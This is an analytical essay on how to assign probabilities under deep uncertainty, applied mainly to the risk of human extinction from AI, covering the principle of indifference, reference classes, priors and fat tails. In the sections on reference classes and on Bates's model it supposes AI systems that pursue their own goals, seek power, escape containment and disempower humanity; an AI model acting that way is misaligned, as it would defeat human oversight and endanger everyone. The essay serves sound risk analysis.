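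Alexander replied on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is the step from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine". He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens may want to study people, buy uranium, win converts to their religion or settle on Venus, or they may be long dead. Someone who lists a hundred outcomes, counts them as equally likely and includes only one where the aliens kill everybody gets a 1% chance of extinction. Adding another hundred harmless outcomes halves that chance. Someone else could list a hundred ways for the aliens to kill everybody and one way for them to leave, and get 99%.

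Alexander starts from the claim that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. His example is "are bloxors greeblic?", a question made of nonsense words. Anyone who gives a different number must therefore be relying on some knowledge. Cowen implies a different number by calling extinction distant, so by this argument he should give his readers a specific case for it.

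This doesn't commit Alexander to a 50% chance of extinction by AI. His figure in that essay was 33%. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) gave 20% for this century. It repeated that a person with no knowledge at all should say 50%, but added that nobody is in that position. Everyone knows that most technologies do not destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time.

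Cowen's essay also supports a better argument, one that doesn't depend on counting scenarios. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a person who knows only that a new one is coming should think extinction improbable. They would need evidence to raise that probability, and much of the evidence about AI consists of stories about the future. Cowen observes that destruction is easier to describe than a society that adapts and carries on, so people who think about AI for long enough become pessimistic whether or not the danger is real. If he is right, a convincing story of doom is weak evidence, as Sempere also held. Sempere worried about a motivated group with few opponents, but the bias Cowen describes would affect even a person thinking alone.

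In this version, uncertainty is a reason to stay near a low starting point based on history. Alexander considers this version too, and objects that history supports other starting points equally well. Cowen's agnosticism also counts against his own forecast that the good from AI "will considerably outweigh the bad", which predicts the long-run effects of a radical technology.

Cowen expects someone to ask whether he would board a plane with no idea whether it could land. He answers that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so staying on the ground is not an option. That may be a reason to go ahead with AI despite a considerable risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

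### The principle of indifference

The 50% for an unknown statement and the 1% for one scenario in a hundred come from the same rule, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle of indifference in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Under this principle, if a person knows of no reason to favour one of several alternatives over another, they are equally probable relative to that person's knowledge. Each face of an ordinary die therefore gets 1/6. Because the principle includes no rule for choosing the list of alternatives, extinction gets 1/2 when the list is "extinction" and "no extinction", but 1/100 when it is one of a hundred listed scenarios.

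Keynes knew that the rule could lead to contradictions. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton retells Keynes's example of a book whose cover nobody has seen. If we have no reason to prefer "red" to "not red", we give red a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black 1/2 and blue 1/2, and the three add up to 3/2. Someone who gives 50% to every uncertain claim about AI makes the same mistake. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will take control but leave people alive" and "people will keep control" cannot all have a probability of 50%, because at most one can be true.

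Deadlines cause a similar problem. A person who knows nothing about when AI might kill everyone might give a 50% chance of extinction by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2126. Together, those answers imply no chance of extinction in the ninety years between.

Alexander's 50% is easier to defend for nonsense words, because nobody has a reason to think a nonsense statement more likely than its negation. If a coin toss decides whether to ask "are bloxors greeblic?" or "are bloxors not greeblic?", the correct answer will be yes half the time, so a person who always says 50% will be perfectly calibrated. "Will AI kill everyone?" does not have this symmetry. People understand the words, and they know the answer is yes only if every last person dies.

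These contradictions can arise without a careless list, even when the unknown is a single measurable quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the chance that a cube's side is at most half a foot. If every length is equally likely, the chance is 1/2. A cube with half-foot sides has faces of a quarter of a square foot, so if every area up to one square foot is equally likely, the chance is 1/4. Its volume is an eighth of a cubic foot, so if every volume up to one cubic foot is equally likely, the chance is 1/8. The problem gives no reason to prefer length, area or volume.

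The cube example also applies to the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose the yearly risk is constant but completely unknown. If someone treats every yearly risk r from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the chance of surviving ten years is the average of (1−r)¹⁰ over that range, which is 1/11. The probability of catastrophe within the decade is then 10/11, or 91%. Someone who instead treats every ten-year risk as equally likely gets 50%. The two people have the same information, but their answers differ by 41 percentage points because they applied the assumption of equal likelihood to different time periods.

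### Attempts to rescue the principle

One repair is to apply indifference only to the most detailed list of possibilities. Two tossed coins can show no heads, one head or two heads, but few people would give each result a probability of 1/3. One head can come about in two ways, so the most detailed list has four outcomes, each with a probability of 1/4. Norton replies that this works because people know how tossed coins behave. If the two coins lie in a collector's display case, the collector has probably put one each way up to show both sides, and then "one head" is close to certain. Many problems also have no most detailed list, since any range of colours or futures can be divided into narrower ranges without end.

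*On Having No Clue* points out that such repairs are circular. The defender justifies equal probabilities by saying that the division into cases is reasonable, then justifies the division by saying that its cases are equally probable. Arguments that count an AI's possible goals also need a way to avoid this circularity.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes used symmetry to choose between conflicting answers to a puzzle that Joseph Bertrand published in the nineteenth century. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and someone draws a line across the circle at random. What is the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle? Bertrand got 1/3 by choosing the line's angle at random from a point on the edge, 1/2 by choosing its distance from the centre, and 1/4 by choosing its midpoint from the whole area of the circle. Jaynes pointed out that the puzzle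 does not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so turning, enlarging or moving the circle should not change the answer. He concluded that only 1/2 meets these conditions, and he got matching results when he threw long straws at a circle on the floor.

Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, showed that all three of Bertrand's answers can satisfy the same symmetries. What counts as moving the circle without changing the problem depends on how someone picks the line, and Jaynes had assumed thrown straws. Drory stood a pointed stick upright on the edge of a circle and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those lines (34%) were longer than the triangle's side, which is consistent with the 1/3 that the symmetries predict for a falling stick. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that if indifference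 requires only that turning the circle makes no difference, it permits every answer from 0 to 1.

Symmetry is therefore useful to someone who already knows the process that produces the outcome. A physicist who knows how the straws are falling can use symmetry to work out the probabilities. Nobody knows of a process that picks the future of AI from a set of possible futures, so we can't yet apply symmetry to it.

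Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, and it is larger when the probabilities are more evenly spread. With two outcomes and natural logarithms, it is about 0.69 for a 50–50 split and 0.33 for 10–90. Under the principle, a person should choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that agree with what they know. This improves on plain indifference because it lets people use partial knowledge, such as the average roll of a loaded die. But someone who knows only a list of outcomes must again give each the same probability, so extinction still has 1/2 on one list and 1/100 on the other. With infinitely many outcomes, there may be no distribution of largest entropy unless someone adds a further condition, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no general theory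 of which condition to add.

Other philosophers conclude that ignorance does not call for any single probability, and some would represent it by a range that may run from 0 to 1.

### What people mean by fifty per cent

People who have never heard of the principle of indifference often behave as if they were using it. In surveys about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer or from smoking, psychologists noticed that more people than expected answered 50%. In the two studies reported in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that this excess appeared when respondents could write in any number and vanished when they chose from a scale with printed options. They concluded that some people write 50% to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying that they have no idea.

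Such answers distort an average. If 80 people say that a catastrophe has a 5% chance and 20 people with no idea write 50%, the average is 14%, although nobody holds that opinion. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) considered how analysts might redistribute the excess 50% answers over the rest of the scale. A survey can also ask respondents directly whether they know. In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then to say whether each answer was a good estimate or they did not know.

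The wording of a question can lead people to divide probability equally among more than two possibilities, so that each gets less than a half. In 2003 the psychologists Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the following week, and asked others how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions are about the same event, but the first suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. In one study with several questions of this kind, 49% of the 53 people given the second type of wording answered with exactly the equal share for the longer list, such as 1/7, compared with 19% of the 41 people given the yes-or-no wording.

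The effect can also raise an estimate. In another study, the event covered more than half of the items on the list, so giving each item an equal chance put the event above 50%. The average answer was 72% with the wording that suggested the list and 61% with the yes-or-no wording. The effect also persisted when people had some relevant knowledge. People who read part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate gave a median chance of success of 40% when the question suggested yes or no, and 23% when it suggested a field of candidates.

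These studies were small, with 20 to 74 people in each group. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of them with 603 Americans. They found the same but weaker pattern in most of the probability judgments. They found no consistent support for the original study in which people chose between real bets, where 23% took the riskier option under the yes-or-no wording and 11% under the other. It is therefore fairly well supported that a question's wording affects the probabilities people state, but much less certain that it affects what they do.

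*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found the same bias in a method that professional risk analysts use, in which they give an assessor a list of events and ask for the probability of each. The answers lean toward equal probabilities for the events on whatever list the analyst supplies. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know. Asking for a range instead of a single number does not remove the bias. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that people's lower and upper limits also shift with the list.

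If the effect carries over to AI, people asked "Will AI cause human extinction?" will give higher probabilities than people asked to divide 100% among ten possible futures, one of which is extinction. The gap should be largest among respondents who know little. If an expert gives the same estimate under both wordings, that is some evidence that they have a real opinion.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of reference class

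Past cases offer a way out of complete ignorance. The simplest method of using them is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives it a probability of

(s+1)/(n+2)

on the next trial. The rule follows from treating the trials as alike and independent, with one unknown underlying chance, and giving every value of that chance from 0 to 1 equal probability before the first trial. With no trials it gives 1/2, so it begins with the 50% of the principle of indifference and lets experience take over.

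To use the rule, one must choose a reference class, the set of past cases to count. Alexander compares two. There have been about a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed humanity. A more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier one about a dozen times in human ancestry, as *Homo erectus* did from *Homo habilis*, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor every time. He takes these as base rates of about 0% and 100%. Laplace's rule makes them slightly less extreme, and the table adds other classes for comparison.

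| Reference class | Cases | Catastrophes | Chance in the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Colliders that people feared would destroy the Earth (RHIC and the LHC) | 2 | 0 | 25% |
| Major inventions, short list | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| Major inventions, Alexander's list | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Inventions, long list | 10,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| More intelligent successor species | 12 | 12 | 93% |

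The rule's estimate of a one in four chance that the next large collider will destroy the Earth is not credible. Two cases have hardly moved it from its starting point of 50%, and it leaves out everything physicists know about strangelets and black holes. The three rows for inventions again depend on how the cases are listed. Counting the steam engine as fifty inventions instead of one changes the estimate, but has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

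The rule's assumption about the unknown chance matters much less than the choice of class. A common alternative from the statistician Harold Jeffreys gives more initial weight to chances near 0 and 1, so the estimate becomes (s+½)/(n+1). This changes the estimate for inventions from 1% to 0.5% and the estimate for successor species from 93% to 96%.

People who debate AI risk call this exchange of analogies "reference class tennis". Some classes are better than others, so it is too soon to accept the view, reported by Alexander, that the only way to win is not to play. The most important test is whether the past cases share the cause that would produce the outcome. Earlier inventions were tools that did nothing unless someone used them, whereas the argument that AI is dangerous relies on systems that pursue their own goals. The record of inventions is therefore a good guide to the extent that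 future AI systems remain tools, but a poor one if they start to act independently and outdo people at most things.

The successor species share the relevant feature, greater intelligence, but they are a poor comparison in other ways. A species can disappear by gradually evolving into the next one rather than by being killed off, and fossils often do not show which happened. The dozen cases also come from a single family of animals that competed for similar food and land, so they are far from independent. None of the earlier species designed its successor or could test it first.

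How cases enter the class also matters. People can count past inventions only because none of them killed everybody, so the class would contain no extinctions even if inventions were quite dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom found the same selection effect in the argument from the Earth's survival. Counting smaller disasters, which leave survivors to record them, can partly correct for it. Picking a class after deciding what the answer should be introduces a different kind of selection. A forecaster can guard against this by asking whether the class would have given sensible forecasts for nuclear weapons or genetic engineering.

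Narrowing a class makes its members more relevant but leaves fewer of them, until AI is the only member and the rule returns to 50%. Keeping several imperfect classes and weighting them is usually better. Suppose someone gives the inventions a 90% chance of being the right guide and the successor species a 10% chance. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. With weights of 95% and 5% it is about 6%, and with equal weights it is 47%. A person who thinks the comparison with successor species is probably wrong can therefore still reach Hubinger's 10%, and only someone almost certain that it is wrong can stay near 1%.

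### Starting low or starting high

We still have to decide which side should bear the burden of proof. In a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, observes that some people who worry about AI seem to start near a 50% chance of catastrophe and expect others to argue them down. They ask how the world would look different if AI were not going to kill everyone, as though a high probability should stand until evidence lowers it. Garfinkel, like many others, starts with a low probability and expects to be argued up. He thinks these different starting points explain much of the variation in estimates, since the available evidence is too weak to bring the two groups into agreement.

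Suppose one person starts with a 50% probability of catastrophe and another starts with 1%, and both accept an argument that is nine times as likely to turn up if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The first person moves to 90%, but the second moves only to about 8%. To reach 10%, the first would need nine-to-one evidence against catastrophe, and the second would need eleven-to-one evidence in favour. Someone who states 10% is therefore claiming to have fairly strong evidence in one direction or the other, unless they started at 10%.

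Facts that nearly everyone accepts favour a starting estimate well below 50%. Humans have survived for a very long time, they live all over the world, and no invention has come close to killing all of them. But these facts do not justify starting at one in a million, because they are weak evidence about machines that are more capable than people. As Alexander remarks, AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so it is not a typical technology. A starting estimate of a few per cent is easier to defend than either one in a million or 50%. Anyone who starts higher because more intelligent species have displaced less intelligent ones should not use that comparison again to raise the estimate.

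People often confuse the question of how probable a catastrophe is with the question of who bears the burden of proof. A burden of proof settles what to do when neither side has persuaded the other. Jurors will acquit a defendant they think is 70% likely to be guilty, and their estimate is still 70% afterwards. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen holds that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom for a risk that is far from certain. He may be right that governments should not restrict AI without a stronger case, but this would not make extinction any less probable.

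This confusion can do harm. Alexander recalls that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either. The doctors took it as their default assumption that the virus did not spread, then treated that assumption as if they had shown it to be true.

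An initial estimate matters most for risks that are hard to study. Garfinkel suggests that when people first hear of a plausible threat to human survival, a credence of around 10% can be reasonable. Most of the worry about extinction from climate change can then fade, because scientists have tested models and records of past temperature changes. The evidence on AI consists of analogies, abstract arguments and observations of systems that may differ greatly from later ones, so the estimate stays near where it began. AI may therefore rank high among feared catastrophes partly because it is difficult to analyse.

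Garfinkel does not think this makes the worry irrational. Suppose a better understanding of AI has a 90% chance of lowering a person's estimate to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. That person should say 10% today, since 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%, even though they will probably be less worried later.

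## What a wider distribution does to the probability of an extreme outcome

Someone who expects further research to change their 10% estimate, like the person in Garfinkel's example, is less sure than someone who expects their estimate to stay at 10%, but both should accept the same bets today. Uncertainty can change a probability when it concerns a quantity that determines whether the catastrophe happens, such as a temperature or a date. Whether the probability rises or falls depends on where the catastrophe lies on that scale.

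### Uncertainty about the probability itself

Let p be the unknown chance of a single event, and let g(p) be the weight that a person gives to each possible value of p. The person's probability for the event is then

P(X) = ∫ p g(p) dp,

which is the average of p. Two people with the same average have the same probability, however wide their distributions are.

Beta distributions are a standard family of curves for unknown quantities between 0 and 1, such as an event's probability p. Beta(a, b) has an average of a/(a+b), so Beta(1, 99) and Beta(100, 9,900) both average 1%. The first is wide, with a 9% chance that p is below 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 3%. The second is narrow, with about a 95% chance that p is between 0.8% and 1.2%. A ticket that pays $100 if the event happens has an expected value of $1 under either distribution.

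They differ in how they respond to evidence. If the event happens s times in n similar trials, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a+s, b+n−s). (Laplace's rule comes from starting with Beta(1, 1).)

| | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(100, 9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability now | 1% | 1% |
| After one trial in which the event happens | 1.98% | 1.01% |
| After 100 trials in which it does not | 0.50% | 0.99% |

A probability is resilient if new evidence would hardly change it. In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2023) compares a coin toss with the question of whether it is before noon in a place he has never heard of. He might answer 50% to both, but a few seconds online would move the second answer close to 0% or 100%. He recommends giving an estimate along with its resilience, for example a 12% chance of famine that he would expect to shift by six points after five more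 hours of work.

Gold and Shendruk's complaint about Hubinger's 10% is largely about resilience. A figure based on little data should move easily in either direction when new evidence arrives.

The spread does matter to someone who can learn more before acting. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and a safety measure that costs 5 would prevent it. At a 10% risk, the measure is worth buying because the expected loss without it is 10. If research could first reveal whether the risk is 1% or 91%, people would buy the measure only at 91%. The 10% average implies a nine in ten chance that the risk is 1%, so their expected cost would fall from 5 to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Research would save nothing if no finding could change the 10% estimate.

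### Thresholds and narrow targets

Suppose a catastrophe happens if some quantity rises above a threshold, and a forecaster's uncertainty about that quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). If the threshold is 3 units above the centre and the standard deviation is σ, the chance of crossing it is 1 − Φ(3/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

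| Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding a threshold 3 above the centre | Chance of exceeding a threshold 3 below the centre | Chance of landing within 1 of the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 99.87% | 68% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 93.3% | 38% |
| 10 | 38% | 62% | 8% |

In the two threshold columns, widening the distribution moves the probability toward 50% and never past it, so the advice to moderate is right in this case. The effect can be large: doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 makes the unlikely crossing fifty times as probable.

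Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is a reason to take both an early and a very late arrival more seriously, though people sometimes draw the opposite lesson. Suppose someone's best guess is that it is twenty years away, with a standard deviation of five years. The chance that it arrives within five years is 0.13%. If they decide that nobody can forecast this so precisely and double the standard deviation, the chance rises to 6.7%.

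The last column of the table shows a different pattern. A capsule returning from the Moon must enter the atmosphere within a narrow range of angles. It will burn up if it comes in too steeply and may skip back into space if it comes in too flat. If the safe range extends 1 unit either side of the expected angle, a standard deviation of 1 gives the crew a 68% chance of a safe entry. A standard deviation of 10 gives them an 8% chance, so the probability of disaster rises from 32% to 92%, well past 50%. Once the distribution is much wider than the safe range, doubling its width halves the chance of a safe entry.

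The same arithmetic makes disaster less likely if only a narrow range of outcomes would be disastrous. Cowen treats extinction this way when he calls it one specific future among many. People who think that nearly any goal an advanced AI might have would be fatal believe instead that only a narrow range of outcomes is safe. Uncertainty alone does not show which range is narrow, so each side needs an argument about AI.

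The centre also has to stay where it was, but a lopsided distribution can have a median and an average that are far apart. Economic damage cannot fall below zero but can be enormous, so analysts often give its logarithm a normal distribution. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 5, the chance that damage exceeds 3 is 41% when the median damage is 1, but only 0.3% when the average damage is 1. The second figure is so low because a few gigantic outcomes account for nearly all of the average, and the typical outcome is close to zero. Anyone who widens such a distribution therefore has to decide whether the original estimate was a median or an average.

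### Middle values and averages

The same choice arises when someone's uncertainty about a risk covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a person gives equal weight to odds of 1 to 10,000, 1 to 100 and 1 to 1. The middle value is about 1%, and averaging the log-odds gives the same answer. But averaging the three probabilities (0.01%, 0.99% and 50%) gives 17%.

For a bet, the right figure is 17%, because about 51 of 300 situations like this one would end in disaster. About 50 of those disasters would come from the roughly 100 situations with even odds of disaster, and about one from the other 200. The middle value describes the typical situation, so it misses most of the danger.

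Spreading the possibilities further apart on the log-odds scale, to odds of 1 to a million, 1 to 100 and 100 to 1, leaves the middle at 1% and raises the average to 33%. Someone whose best guess is 1%, but who is unsure by a factor of a hundred either way, may therefore have to state a much higher probability. The average depends almost entirely on the weight given to the worst case. In the first example, if even odds get a weight of 5% and the two lower possibilities share the rest equally, the average falls from 17% to 3%.

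### The empty galaxy

The best-known use of this kind of reasoning concerns the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why there was no sign of other civilizations in a galaxy with so many stars. Astronomers often estimate their number, N, with the Drake equation:

N = R\* · f_p · n_e · f_l · f_i · f_c · L.

The factors are the yearly rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets in each such system, the fractions of those planets that develop life, intelligence and detectable technology, and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Researchers usually use one best guess for each factor.

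*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) uses a toy example to show what goes wrong when best guesses replace ranges. Nine factors multiply to give the chance that a star has a civilization, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations is then 100, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When a computer instead draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

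The expected number of civilizations is 100 in both calculations, but the median in the second is only about 9, because a few draws with large factors produce thousands of civilizations and pull up the average. When several factors are small, an empty galaxy is likely.

For their main estimate, Sandberg and colleagues replaced the toy ranges with ones based on current science. The range for the origin of life is by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how improbable the necessary chemistry is. With these ranges, N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. It has a 52% chance of being below 1, which they treat as the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy.

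The figure of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and a biologist could reasonably choose a much smaller one. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also includes a calculation that does not use this figure. It combines published estimates of each factor at random and gives a 30% chance that humanity is alone. This result is more persuasive because 64% of the published estimates for N itself were above 100, which would have made an empty galaxy seem practically impossible.

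The silence of the galaxy is weak evidence of a short future for humanity, provided that uncertainty about the steps that lead to a civilization exceeds about seven orders of magnitude. Some people take the silence as a sign that civilizations tend to destroy themselves soon after they develop advanced technology, but it mainly lowers the estimates of the most uncertain factors. In the main model, it cuts the median for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, depending on what one assumes astronomers could have detected. It cuts the median lifetime of a civilization by a factor of about two at most.

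### The same method applied to AI

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a contest on AI forecasts, applies this method to the chance that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Its model, adapted from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has six steps that must all happen for that outcome. They include strong incentives to build powerful AI systems that can plan, difficulty in aligning them, and a failure to contain one that seeks power. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums on AI risk and related topics to estimate the probability of each step.

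Combining the typical answers gives an overall risk of 18.7%. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiply them, and repeat this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty was 50% or higher. One very low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't offset it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

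Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6%, calculated by averaging the log-odds of the simulation's 5,000 results. The ordinary average of the same results was 9.65%, about six times as high, which is enough to change what a government or a funder would do.

If the 5,000 results represent one person's uncertainty, the averaging rule gives 9.65%. The comparison with the Fermi paradox doesn't support the lower figure. Sandberg and colleagues also took an ordinary average, but of the chance of an empty galaxy, whereas earlier writers averaged the number of civilizations. That chance falls very steeply as the number rises, so replacing the range of possible numbers with its average is a serious mistake. In the AI model, the product of the six steps is already the probability in question, so it is correct to average it directly.

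A harder problem for the simulation is that it treats the answers at different steps as unrelated. A reader of the essay imagined one person who gives 10% at every step and another who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an average of 47%. Picking each step at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.6%, because most of the picks describe a mixture that neither of them believes. In reply to such worries, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. The ordinary average rose from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the average by log-odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. (Whether to average different people's numbers in the ordinary way or by their log-odds is a separate question, since forecasters may share evidence or lack it.)

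Dependence matters as much in a model where catastrophe requires several protections to fail. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) comments on such a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in which humanity perishes only if every layer of protection fails. He argues that a person with no reason to favour any possibility should give doom a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers are related. For example, four independent layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time. If the layers instead share one unknown failure rate, and every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, all four will fail 20% of the time.

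Bates's advice to find out which situation we are in still holds. Bates compares it to buying a house where the yearly chance of an electrical fire is 50% if a certain bad electrician did the wiring and 1% if somebody else did. A policy designed for the average risk suits neither case, so the sensible first step is to find out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to study AI risk, but not a reason to quote a lower probability in the meantime.

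### Risks that recur every year

Averaging an uncertain risk before calculating also gives the wrong answer when people face the risk repeatedly. A known risk of 1% a year gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe in a century, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63. If there is instead a 10% chance that the yearly risk is 10%, and otherwise no risk, the chance of catastrophe in the first year is still 1%. But the chance over the century is only 10%, because catastrophe is almost certain if the risk exists and impossible if it doesn't.

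If r is an unknown but constant yearly risk, the chance of surviving n years is the average of (1−r)ⁿ over the possible values of r. The curve of (1−r)ⁿ against r bends upward, so this average is at least as high as the chance of survival calculated from the average risk. Doubt about a constant yearly risk therefore lowers the total probability of catastrophe, as long as the first-year probability stays the same. In this example, the total falls from above 50% to far below it.

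The uncertainty has to be about a lasting fact. If each year had a separate 10% chance of carrying a 10% risk, every year would carry an independent 1% risk and the total would return to 63%. Nuclear war probably involves both kinds of uncertainty, since the danger depends partly on how reliable the weapons and warning systems are and partly on who happens to be in power.

Surviving for a while also lowers the estimate in the uncertain case. After twenty years without a catastrophe, the chance that the risk is real falls from 10% to 1.3%, and the next year's risk falls from 1% to 0.13%. A known annual risk of 1% would stay at 1%. This update is open to dispute for hazards that would leave nobody alive to make it, for the reason Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the Earth's survival. The 10% total does not depend on the update, because it is a forecast made at the start.

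### Fat tails and climate damage

So far the size of the harm has stayed fixed. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman studied what happens when nobody knows how bad the worst outcomes could be. He started from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. From 22 studies he inferred a 5% chance that it exceeds 7°C. After allowing for greenhouse gases that soils and permafrost might release as they warm, he estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his theorem does not depend on them.

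The theorem begins with a normally distributed quantity whose standard deviation people have to estimate from limited data. Averaging over the possible standard deviations produces a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than exponentially. On a normal curve, the chance of a value more than 5 standard deviations above the centre is about one in 3.5 million. On a Student-t curve with ten degrees of freedom, which corresponds to roughly ten observations, the chance of a value equally far out is about one in 3,700. More data makes the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as the normal curve's.

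Weitzman then weighted these probabilities by the harm. He used a standard welfare function, in which an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer society. With his usual parameter value, a dollar becomes 100 times as valuable if consumption falls to a tenth of its present level. For larger and larger proportional falls in consumption, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially while the probability of such a fall shrinks much more slowly, so the expected value of setting aside a dollar for the future is infinite.

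To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a floor below which consumption cannot fall, and tied it to how much a society would pay to reduce the chance of its own destruction. The floor is about 1% of today's consumption if the society values its survival at 100 times a year's consumption, and about 0.1% if it values it at 1,000 times. He proved in his "dismal theorem" that the expected value grows without limit as the value of survival does. He acknowledged that analysts can cut off the tail, but argued that the result then depends heavily on where they cut it, which nobody knows how to decide.

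The economist William Nordhaus objected to both halves of Weitzman's argument. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he pointed out that a society with Weitzman's unbounded preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that had only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of hitting the Earth. Real societies accept tiny chances of ruin when prevention costs too much. Pindyck (2011), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, agreed that the distributions are probably fat-tailed but noted that, in the standard model, people would then give up close to 100% of GDP to cut emissions. When he limited how valuable an extra dollar can become, the infinity disappeared, and a thin-tailed distribution could sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one.

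Fat tails alone are also not enough to make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. Nordhaus showed in a simplified model that it stays finite unless a measure of risk aversion is at least one more than the exponent that describes how fast the tail thins out. He looked at falls in output per head in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and estimated exponents of roughly 2.3 to 4.5. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, but Weitzman used 2. This evidence is weaker than it looks because no country in the data went through the collapse of civilization that Weitzman's theorem is about.

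Nordhaus's criticism of the temperature figures is stronger. Weitzman had averaged the upper limits of the 22 studies, which gives a study with little data the same weight as one with a lot. Nordhaus argued that the studies should be combined first, and that ice-core records rule out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C. Later research supports him. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change concluded in 2021 that the sensitivity is very likely between 2°C and 5°C.

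Weitzman (2011) replied to his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. Those ideas hold without the infinity. Extreme outcomes are more likely when the width of a distribution is uncertain than when it is treated as known, and if they are bad enough, they can dominate a decision even at a probability of one in 3,700.

### Ruin

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb, with Read and colleagues (2014), takes a more radical view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, concluding that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, like that of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot return to the table. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined "with probability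 1". At a risk of one in 10,000 per exposure, the chance of ruin is 63% after 10,000 exposures and over 99% after 50,000.

The mathematics is right for a constant risk. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The conclusion also fails if there may be no risk at all, as in the example where the total over a century was 10%. A civilization that learns to control a dangerous technology could therefore survive it, and its chances depend more on how fast the risk falls than on whether the risk was ever above zero.

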